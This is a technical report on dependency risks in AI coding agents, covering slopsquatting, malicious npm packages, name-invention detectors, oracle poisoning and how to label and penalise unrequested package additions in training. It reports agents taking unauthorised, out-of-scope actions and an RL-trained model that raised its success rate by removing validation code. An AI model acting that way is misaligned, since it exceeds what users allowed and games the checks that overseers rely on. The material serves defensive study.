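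**Download counts** are weak evidence of whether a package is safe. A useful new package may have very few downloads, while Eriksen's experience suggests that automated systems download even an empty one 60 to 100 times on its first day. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a malicious package that had recorded millions of downloads.

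Attackers can also take over packages that are already popular. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August 2026, a self-spreading program called ChainDrop infected packages that together are installed more than two billion times a month. A Russian news report, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), puts the total at 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. The attack started with keyv, which is downloaded 154 million times a week.

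**Publisher and provenance.** Durnas recommends looking at who registered a package and when, instead of how many people download it. This would help with the August flood, whose accounts had almost no history, but it helps less when the registry supplies little information. Raj and Sahu note that PyPI's public interface shows a package's maintainers only to administrators, so a program may count zero maintainers for a good project.

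A release with provenance can still be malicious. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes an attack on a code generator with 671,000 downloads a month. A flaw in the project's release process let any GitHub user release their own code by opening a pull request and commenting "npm publish". On 28 August 2026, an attacker used this flaw to publish ten malicious versions through trusted publishing, without stealing an npm password or token. The ChainDrop attackers also used trusted publishing for their malicious version of keyv. In both cases the publisher was genuine, so checking the publisher would have found nothing wrong.

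Checking a new name's similarity to known names is designed to catch typosquatting. In 2017, an attacker published crossenv in imitation of the popular cross-env, and npm now rejects new names that are too close to existing ones. The check is less useful against slopsquatting, because most invented names are not simple misspellings. The name react-codeshift is at least five single-character edits away from each of the two names it seems to combine. A looser limit would catch it but would also flag a great many legitimate packages. Comparing new names only with popular packages reduces the false alarms, but someone has to keep the list up to date.

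### What trained and calibrated detectors add

Each of these checks makes different mistakes, so it makes sense to combine them. Raj and Sahu's detector first looks a name up on PyPI. If the package exists, a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees) classifies it using ten features. Eight come from the name, such as its length and whether it contains words like "super" or "magic". The other two are the number of maintainers and whether the package lists a GitHub address.

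The classifier relies mostly on those last two features, which account for 82% of the total by the usual measure of feature importance. Raj and Sahu therefore compared it with a rule that flags a package only if it has neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub address. The rule had an average F1 score of 0.99 and the classifier 0.98, where F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and 1 is perfect. A stricter rule, which flagged a package if either was missing, scored only 0.55 because genuine packages can also lack one of them.

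These scores are weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against real attackers. Each model's test set contained only 2 to 12 invented names. A name that nobody has registered has no maintainers and no GitHub address, so the classifier may partly be repeating the existence check. Raj and Sahu also didn't test it against attackers who fill in convincing details, and adding a GitHub address to a malicious package takes seconds. The classifier can also wrongly flag genuine new packages for months.

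Raj and Sahu also used the detector to trigger retries. Llama 3.1 8B passed on the first attempt for 186 of 300 prompts, and a retry fixed 28 more. A larger Llama model then tried 85 of the remaining prompts and fixed 14, bringing the total to 76%. Some of the answers that still failed were probably fine, because the detector also flags correct imports such as PIL. The two models often invented the same names. Raj and Sahu suggest using a second model from a different family, but they haven't tested this.

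Hillah and colleagues' detector gives each warning a probability, so that a project can block some packages and send others to a reviewer. A name that is missing from PyPI gets 0.98. A recently registered package with an empty author field gets 0.30, which comes from this formula:

```
probability = (3 + confirmed problems) / (10 + all reviewed cases)
```

With no reviewed cases, the result is 3/10. One false alarm lowers it to 3/11 (0.27), and twenty lower it to 3/30 (0.10). The researchers chose the starting values of 3 and 10 by judgement rather than measurement, and kept them small so that reviewed cases would soon outweigh them. A project might review anything above 0.20 and block only what is above 0.90.

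The test used 1,734 answers, 600 of them from prompts about obscure or invented libraries. Using the registry alone, the detector flagged 225 answers. It was correct on 95.6% of those and found 88.1% of the answers with a missing package. Also checking the age, author and description of existing packages added ten flags, all of them wrong, which lowered the share of correct flags to 91.5%.

All ten additional flags came from two young packages with empty author fields. The test counts these flags as errors because both packages exist, which is a limitation of the test, since an attacker's package would exist too. Hillah and colleagues don't claim that either package is malicious, and neither was listed as malware in OSV. The models didn't invent the names, which were in the prompts. The result shows that such a detector can flag registered packages that an existence check would pass, but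 not how often those flags would be right. Measuring that would require a set of registered names whose owners' intentions are known.

### Preventing invented names while a model writes

Djire and colleagues tested seven defences applied while a model generates its answer. Five change how the model chooses tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Contrastive decoding favours tokens to which a larger model assigns a much higher probability than a smaller one does, and two related methods compare early and late layers within one model. In nudging, a small helper model supplies the next token when the main model's confidence is low. The other two defences are retrieval, which adds information about real packages to the prompt, and self-refinement, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer.

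Retrieval reduced the rate of invented names in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language, which means that it failed to help in almost half. A low rate can also be misleading, because a model that names no packages at all invents none. Djire and colleagues therefore measured usefulness as well. For each task, let G be the set of packages the model names, and R a reference set of real packages whose descriptions resemble the task's. Then:

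```
precision = |G ∩ R| / |G|
recall    = |G ∩ R| / |R|
utility   = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

If a model names four packages and two are among the five in the reference set, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and utility is about 0.44. An empty answer scores zero. Greedy decoding had the best average balance between avoiding invented names and staying useful. One weakness of the measure is that it counts a suitable package as useless if its description uses different words. It also doesn't account for whether a project needs another package.

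The ranking changed when the prompts themselves contained invented names, with retrieval and self-refinement doing better than every method that only changes how tokens are chosen. The model probably assigns a high probability to a name in the prompt, whichever decoding method is used. An agent working from bad documentation is in much the same position, so looking packages up is probably a better defence for agents than changing the decoding method.

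### When the attacker can change the registry

Most of these defences treat the registry as an oracle, a source of answers that a program assumes are correct. Anyone can add a package to a public registry, so an attacker can change some of those answers. Churilov describes a method from later work by Spracklen and colleagues that trains a model to stop producing invented names, using the registry to determine which names are invented. Spracklen and colleagues note that an attacker who registers an invented name first can reverse its label, so the training would treat the attacker's package as a correct answer. Researchers call this oracle poisoning.

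Retrieval has a similar weakness. If the search covers a public registry, a planted package with a persuasive description can end up in the prompt. PromptMink's lures would suit this well because their documentation is carefully written.

Churilov's experiment suggests that the problem is currently rare, since people registered only about 1% of the invented names in six months, and only one of those registrations is known to have contained malware. But those names were not known to be part of anyone's training data. If an attacker learned that a company was using the live registry to label names, they could register a few hundred of them for free.

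A trainer can protect against later registrations by using a copy of the registry saved before anyone collected the names. But the copy soon becomes outdated, as the lists behind Churilov's earlier results did. Churilov's current method avoids this problem by comparing each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer.

The trainer has to compare the package's registration date with the date of the model's first known use of the name. If the trainer uses only the date of the latest answer, an attacker can pass the check by registering the name just before the next round of training. A reward that checked only whether a package exists would have started approving react-codeshift on the day Eriksen registered it.

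## Deciding whether an added package was requested or needed

A package can have a trustworthy publisher and a clean security record even if nobody requested it and the project doesn't need it. The manifest and lockfile can't show whether it was requested or needed, so the evidence has to come from the request, the project's instructions, the code and its tests.

### Signs that someone asked for the package

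The best evidence that a package was requested is a task that names it, as in "parse these dates with package-b". A program can search the task for the names of new packages, but a match isn't always a request, because the name may appear in a pasted error message or in a sentence such as "we are trying to get rid of package-b". A request for a package also covers its transitive dependencies, but not a different package with a similar name.

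A package named in the request must still be checked for existence and safety. Sharma and colleagues told Claude Code to add a package that didn't exist and not to look it up in the registry. Claude edited the manifest as instructed, and only the researchers' tool blocked the change.

Whether an addition was requested also depends on whose words the agent was following. Text on a web page that the agent read is not a request from the user, but a message from a tool that the user installed may be. Agents sometimes have trouble with this distinction. When Sharma and colleagues' tool specified which version to use, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text the agent reads) in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs. OpenCode, the software around the model, had passed on the message as an ordinary error from the file-writing tool. Claude Code's built-in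 instructions tell the model to treat such messages as coming from the user, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed the same suggestions without voicing any suspicion. Someone labelling these runs would need to know that the tool was installed, or the changes it ordered would look like changes the agent had made unprompted.

Project instructions are the next source of evidence. A ban on new packages is strong evidence against an addition, unless the user's task overrides it by naming a package. Permission to add packages is weaker evidence in favour of an addition. The prompts in *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, include an instruction to update requirements.txt "with any new dependencies you need". This allows necessary packages but doesn't request any in particular, so each one must still be checked for whether it was needed.

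An agent may not have obeyed a limit even if the prompt stated it. Qu and colleagues measured a 17-point drop in Claude Code's rate of overeager actions when they stated the permitted scope, but they measured it on 76 hand-picked scenarios. In their full set of 500, which also varied the wording, the files and other features, the rate for the same model was 14.4% with no stated limit and still about 11.8% with an explicit one.

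A task can also call for a capability that the project lacks. One of Sharma and colleagues' prompts is for a Python project that does heavy array and matrix computations. Many programmers would read this as a request for NumPy, the usual library for such work, although the prompt doesn't mention it. A task implies the need for a package more strongly when it names an outside product. A project that must connect to a particular database for the first time almost certainly needs a driver for it, though not necessarily the one the agent picked.

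Finally, many benchmark and training tasks come from real pull requests, so they have an accepted human fix to compare with. If the developer added the same package, it probably suits the task. This is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because a pull request may add packages for reasons unrelated to the part that became the task.

The absence of a package from the human fix proves even less about whether the agent needed it. The developer may have used another package for the same job. Singla and colleagues note that dependency choices rarely have a single correct answer, so an agent can choose well and still differ from the developer. The available packages also change over time. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark built from scientific software, recreates an environment for each pull request with roughly the packages of that time. If that environment already contains a package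 that the human fix introduced, an agent can import it without installing anything, and the two manifests will differ for a reason unrelated to the agent's judgement.

A human fix with no new packages proves that the task was possible without one, but most tasks can be done without a new package if someone writes enough code.

### Testing whether the task needed it

#### Does the code use the package?

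The cheapest test is to look for imports. For Python, a program called deptry compares the packages a project declares with the ones its code imports. deptry's *Rules & Violations* lists four problems it can report:

| Code | Problem |
|---|---|
| DEP001 | The code imports a package that the project doesn't declare |
| DEP002 | The project declares a package that the code doesn't use |
| DEP003 | The code imports a transitive package directly |
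| DEP004 | Ordinary code uses a package declared only for development |

DEP002 is the test of need. DEP001 and DEP003 are useful for finding packages that an agent used without declaring them. The sample output on deptry's PyPI page includes this line:

```
pyproject.toml: DEP002 'pandas' defined as a dependency but not used in the codebase
```

The program should run on both base and head, and only reports that are new in the head should count against the agent, because projects often have unneeded packages already. *Rethinking Software Supply Chains in the Age of Generative Systems* (Singla, 2026) cites a study of server-side JavaScript in which 13.8% of direct dependencies were bloated, meaning the project didn't need them.

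One of the two main causes of false alarms is the difference between distribution names and import names. According to release notes that Safety CLI reproduces, deptry guesses the import name only if the package doesn't provide it and the user hasn't supplied a mapping. A simple guess wouldn't turn opencv-python into cv2, so it is best to run deptry where the packages are installed.

The second cause is packages that a project uses without importing them. SQLAlchemy, a database library, can load the driver psycopg2 because its name appears in a connection address, and no source file has to import it. deptry's *Usage & Configuration* explains how to exempt such a package from one rule:

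```
[tool.deptry.per_rule_ignores]
DEP002 = ["psycopg2"]
```

LinuxLinks' *deptry check dependency issues* notes that comments in the source code can also switch off a warning. An agent could use either method to hide an unused package, so a reviewer should run the check with the settings from the base version and look at any new exemptions separately.

If the code never uses an added package, that is good evidence that the addition was unrequested. Finding calls to the package does little to show that it was needed, because an agent that installs a package usually writes code that calls it, as Claude did in Vangala and Malik's Python tasks.

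#### Could something already available do the job?

This test is more informative and harder to automate. A reviewer or language model lists the package functions that the new code calls and looks for equivalents in the standard library, the project's own code and its existing packages. The reviewer or model then rewrites the calls to use those equivalents and reruns the project's tests.

Whether the standard library makes a package unnecessary depends on which versions of the language the project supports. Arch Linux's *False positive with python imports* concerns autopep8, a code formatter that needs the package tomli only on Python versions before 3.11. Later versions include the same functionality under the name tomllib. A reviewer who tested only on a recent version would call tomli unnecessary, but removing it would break autopep8 for anyone using an older one. deptry checks for standard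 library modules mistakenly listed as dependencies, but that wouldn't help much here because tomli and tomllib have different names.

The lockfile may already contain a suitable package, but only as a transitive dependency. To use it properly, the project has to declare it, which adds a direct dependency but no new outside code. This is usually better than adding a second package for the same job, but it still shows up as an addition.

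The typical error in this test is to treat an alternative as equivalent to the added package when it isn't. Two date libraries may both parse the dates in the test suite but handle leap seconds or missing time zones differently. The agent may have added a seemingly redundant package to handle a case that the test suite doesn't cover.

#### Do the tests pass without it?

To check whether an added package is needed, a program deletes it from the manifest, rebuilds the lockfile, installs everything afresh and runs the tests. If they pass, the tested code doesn't need the package. A failure is much less informative, because code written to use package-b will fail without it even if package-a could have done the same work. Simple deletion therefore tends to make packages look necessary.

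Testing whether new code can replace the package has the opposite tendency. Singla studied nine popular npm packages, including the web framework express, the HTTP client axios and the utility library lodash, in 180 pairings of a package with a project that used it. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had to replace each package with local code that provided only the features the project used. The rewritten projects passed 99.8% of the checks they had passed before, and 166 of the 180 passed all of them. If a package counted as unnecessary whenever an agent could finish the task without it, almost every package would therefore be unnecessary, including some that nearly any developer would be happy to install.

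Those results probably overstate how good the replacements were. The projects had to have working tests and make fairly limited use of the package, and the agent could read the package's source code. Average test coverage of the new code ranged from below 30% to over 90% depending on the package, so the tests may have missed much of it. None of the nine packages was a cryptography library, where a disastrous mistake can pass every test.

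Deciding how much code to write by hand to avoid adding a package is a matter of judgement, and the answer may be changing. In *Software Supply Chains are Dead*, Singla and Davis (2026) doubt that the benefits of adopting a dependency still outweigh the burden of maintaining it, since attacks have made outside code riskier and generative AI has made new code easier to write. For labelling, a stricter and more stable rule is to call a package unnecessary only if the project or the standard library already provides what the task needs. A package can also count as unnecessary if a few obvious lines of new code would replace it, but not if replacing it would mean rewriting a library.

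### DepDec-Bench, a proposed benchmark

In January 2026, Singla and colleagues proposed DepDec-Bench, which would test whether agents make good decisions about dependencies. Each task gives the agent a fixed version of a real project and asks for a patch, which may change both the code and the manifest. There are four families of task:

| Family | Situation | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse-available | The project already has a suitable package | Use it, without adding another or rewriting its functions |
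| Justified-add | The project lacks a capability that the task requires | Add a package that the policy allows |
| Avoid-unnecessary | A new package would work but isn't justified | Use the standard library or the project's own code |
| Policy-safe selection | The task requires a version change | Choose a version with no known vulnerability and no ban |

Agents can attempt each task in two tracks. In the first, the prompt states the policy on dependencies, so the score measures whether agents follow instructions. In the second, the prompt omits the policy and the benchmark scores the result against rules the agent hasn't seen, which measures whether agents choose well on their own.

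In one example from the proposal, the agent has to repair failing tests for ISO 8601 dates under the policy "No new dependencies". A patch passes if it calls `isoparse` from dateutil, which the project already has. It fails if it adds a parsing package or reimplements the parsing. These rules don't seem to cover a patch that calls Python's own `datetime.fromisoformat`, which has accepted most ISO 8601 dates since version 3.11 and requires neither a new package nor new parsing code.

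The second example includes no policy. The agent has to fix how the software verifies digital signatures on incoming messages, using ECDSA P-256. A patch passes if it uses an approved cryptography library and fails if it contains home-made cryptography or an unapproved package. This is a sensible standard for cryptography, but an agent that can't see the approved list could choose a good library and still fail.

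After applying the patch and running the tests, the benchmark would report five things:

- The reuse score shows whether the patch used a suitable existing package. The package counts only if there is evidence that it ran, such as a record of loaded modules, so an import that nothing calls may not be enough.
- The unnecessary-add penalty applies if the patch adds a package although existing packages or the standard library could do the job.
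- Constraint compliance covers the lists of approved and banned packages.
- Vulnerability compliance checks each chosen version against the vulnerabilities known on a set date.
- Remediation disruption applies after a bad choice, and records whether reaching an acceptable version takes a bug-fix, minor or major upgrade.

Singla and colleagues also plan pairs of tasks that are identical except that only one of the two projects already has a suitable package. An agent that always adds packages, or never does, would fail one task in each pair. They want to compare agents against simple rules as well, such as always preferring an existing package. If such a rule scored as well as a leading model, the tasks would be too easy to measure judgement.

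DepDec-Bench doesn't appear to have produced results yet. In May 2026, Singla's thesis still listed building such a benchmark as future work. Other evaluations test parts of the same problem. Qu and colleagues include 25 "package overreach" scenarios and use fixed rules to judge whether the agent went too far. Claude Code did so in 20.0% of runs, Gemini CLI in 7.2%, Codex CLI in 4.0% and OpenHands in none. Claude Code's figure represents 5 of 25 runs, apparently all with the Chinese model GLM-4.6 rather than Claude.

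*Update from Hell* tests almost the reverse skill, with 203 tasks in which an upgrade has broken a project and the agent has to repair the code. The best agent, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, succeeded in 49.3% of them. Sharma and colleagues score whether versions are current, but not whether the project needed the package. None of these measures whether an agent adds a package when the task requires one and refrains when it doesn't.

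### Turning the evidence into a label

The evidence supports four labels: requested, needed but not named, unrequested, and undecided. Each change gets the label of the first row in the table that fits it.

| Label | Added package | Upgrade or downgrade | Removed package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The user or the project's instructions ask for this package | They ask for this version, or for an update of this package | They ask for its removal |
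| Needed but not named | The task requires something that the project and the standard library don't offer, and no rule forbids the package | The task requires a function or fix that the old version lacks, or another requested package requires the new version | The requested change replaces the package's last use, or the package conflicts with a requested one |
| Unrequested | Nothing uses the package, or the project or standard library already offers what it does | The agent's code works equally well with the old version | Code still uses the package, or the task had nothing to do with it |
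| Undecided | For example, a rule forbids a package that the task seems to need | For example, no test covers the code that uses the package | For example, another program may load the package by name |

The undecided row matters because forcing a choice would turn missing evidence into errors. A typical case is a ban that conflicts with the task. The agent should have asked the user, but the package may well have been necessary, so neither "unrequested" nor "needed" fits it.

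We can test whether a version change was needed by restoring the old version, keeping the agent's other edits and running the tests. *Update from Hell* similarly separates the version change from the code repairs to confirm that the upgrade breaks the project and that the repair is necessary. A request to clear security warnings makes many upgrades necessary without naming them, so these upgrades belong in the second row. Lockfile churn should get no label because it doesn't reflect a decision by the agent.

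In the date-parsing example, package-b is an unrequested addition. The user asked the agent to fix a failing test and mentioned no packages, and the project had no instructions about dependencies. The task didn't need package-b either, because package-a, already in the project, can parse dates with a time-zone offset. When a reviewer rewrites the parser to use package-a, the test passes. Only the search for an alternative shows that package-b was unnecessary, since package-b passes the import test and the date test fails when it is deleted, both because the agent's new parser calls it.

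Package-c doesn't need its own label, because package-b brought it in and removing package-b will also remove it. Package-b didn't cause package-d's upgrade from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3. If the command log shows that the agent ran `npm update`, the change is an unrequested upgrade. Otherwise, the cause is unclear and the label is "undecided".

Small changes to the example would change the result. If the user had written "use package-b", the addition would be requested, even though package-a would have been enough. If package-a could parse offsets only in version 3 or later, the agent would have had to choose between a major upgrade, which might break other code, and a second date library. Either could be reasonable, and a reviewer who doesn't know the project should probably choose "undecided".

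### What the extra tests do for precision

This example uses **invented numbers** to show why these tests are useful. Suppose agents open 1,000 pull requests. In 120 of them, the lockfile gains at least one package, and 50 of those also add one direct dependency each. A careful reviewer finds that users requested 20 of these 50 dependencies, that the task needed another 18, and that the other 12 were neither requested nor needed, so they count as unrequested.

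Precision is the share of flagged pull requests that really contain an unrequested addition:

```
precision = correctly flagged / all flagged
```

A rule that flags any lockfile growth is correct for 12 of 120 pull requests. A rule that flags any new direct dependency is correct for 12 of 50. The tests of need are imperfect, so suppose they flag 9 of the 12 unrequested packages and 3 of the 18 needed ones. They also flag 4 of the 20 requested packages, because users sometimes ask for packages they don't need. Searching the task for each flagged package's name then removes those 4 from the results.

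| Rule | Flagged | Correct | Precision | Share of the 12 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any lockfile growth | 120 | 12 | 10% | 100% |
| Any new direct dependency | 50 | 12 | 24% | 100% |
| New direct dependency that fails a test of need | 16 | 9 | 56% | 75% |
| The same, if the task doesn't name it | 12 | 9 | 75% | 75% |

Reading the manifest instead of the lockfile more than doubles precision with almost no extra work, and in this example it loses none of the unrequested packages. Testing whether each package is needed raises precision much further, but it misses a quarter of the unrequested packages and takes far more work.

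Precision also depends on how common unrequested additions are. If there were 4 instead of 12 and the tests were just as accurate, the last rule would find 3 of them and still raise 3 false alarms, so its precision would drop from 75% to 50%. The example assumes 50 additions per 1,000 pull requests, while *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found additions in only 1.3% of pull requests. A team should therefore measure precision on its own projects before relying on a rule.

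For a reviewer, 24% may be good enough, since looking at 50 manifest lines takes little time. False alarms matter more in training, because each one penalizes the agent for something it did right.

### Using the label in training

No published training method appears to score whether an agent's added packages were requested or needed. *WEAVE*, for example, uses a reward with four parts, which in simplified form are:

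```
reward = a × share of the new tests passed
       + b × partial credit that respects the order of the task's parts
       + c × whole task solved
       − d × old tests broken
```

All four come from running tests on the finished patch, so a solution to the date-parsing task that uses package-a and one that installs package-b would get the same reward. *SNARE* (2026), which measures overeager behaviour, likewise criticises benchmarks that score only task completion for counting runs with out-of-scope side effects as successes. In its tests, 19.51% of runs on harmless tasks included some kind of unauthorised action.

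Training can change parts of an agent's behaviour that the reward ignores. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair broken builds, and 80% of the training data concerned dependencies. After training, the model used far fewer kinds of tools and chose its tool for upgrading dependencies 14% of the time. That makes sense for broken builds, but an agent with the same habit might upgrade packages that have nothing wrong with them, and a reward based on tests would seldom penalise this. Longer training raised the success rate to 65%, but the model achieved this by removing validation code.

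The simplest correction is a fixed penalty for every new package, but this would push agents to write their own substitutes, and Singla's experiment suggests that these would usually pass the tests. Agents would then be rewarded for writing their own cryptography instead of using an established library, which DepDec-Bench counts as a failure.

It is better to penalise only additions labelled "unrequested", not packages that were requested or needed. Undecided cases should be neither penalised nor rewarded. The penalty has to be smaller than the reward for completing the task, or an agent would do better to give up than to add a package.

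Even this leaves a small pressure in the wrong direction. Take the invented numbers again and suppose that a completed task earns 1 point and a flagged package costs 0.2. The last rule flags 9 of 12 unrequested packages and 3 of 18 needed ones, so the average penalties are:

```
unrequested package:  0.2 × 9/12 = 0.15
needed package:       0.2 × 3/18 ≈ 0.03
hand-written code:    0
```

The agent loses much more by adding an unrequested package than by adding a needed one, as intended. But it loses nothing by writing the code by hand, so it gains about 0.03 points on average when it avoids a package that the task needed. Reinforcement learning can amplify small advantages over many attempts, so the trainer also has to penalise bad hand-written substitutes, at least in areas such as cryptography where the right choice is clear.

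Singla and colleagues' paired tasks would help here. If half of the training tasks already have a suitable package and the other half need a new one, an agent can't do well by always adding packages or always avoiding them. Trainers can build such pairs by removing a package from a working project, and they know the correct label in advance, which avoids most labelling errors. Only some tasks should state a policy, because Qu and colleagues warn that when a prompt spells out the permitted scope, an agent may match its actions to that text and never learn to infer the limits.

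*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a behavioural rule that scores how accurately the agent finds the relevant files, balancing finding all of them against searching too broadly. A dependency rule could score package additions in much the same way, giving credit for adding what the task needs and deducting for anything extra.

A trainer who isn't ready to use the label in a reward can use it to select training examples. When a model learns by imitating successful runs, the trainer can leave out runs with unrequested additions and keep runs in which the agent added a package for a good reason. Removing every run with a new package would leave the model with no examples of a justified addition.
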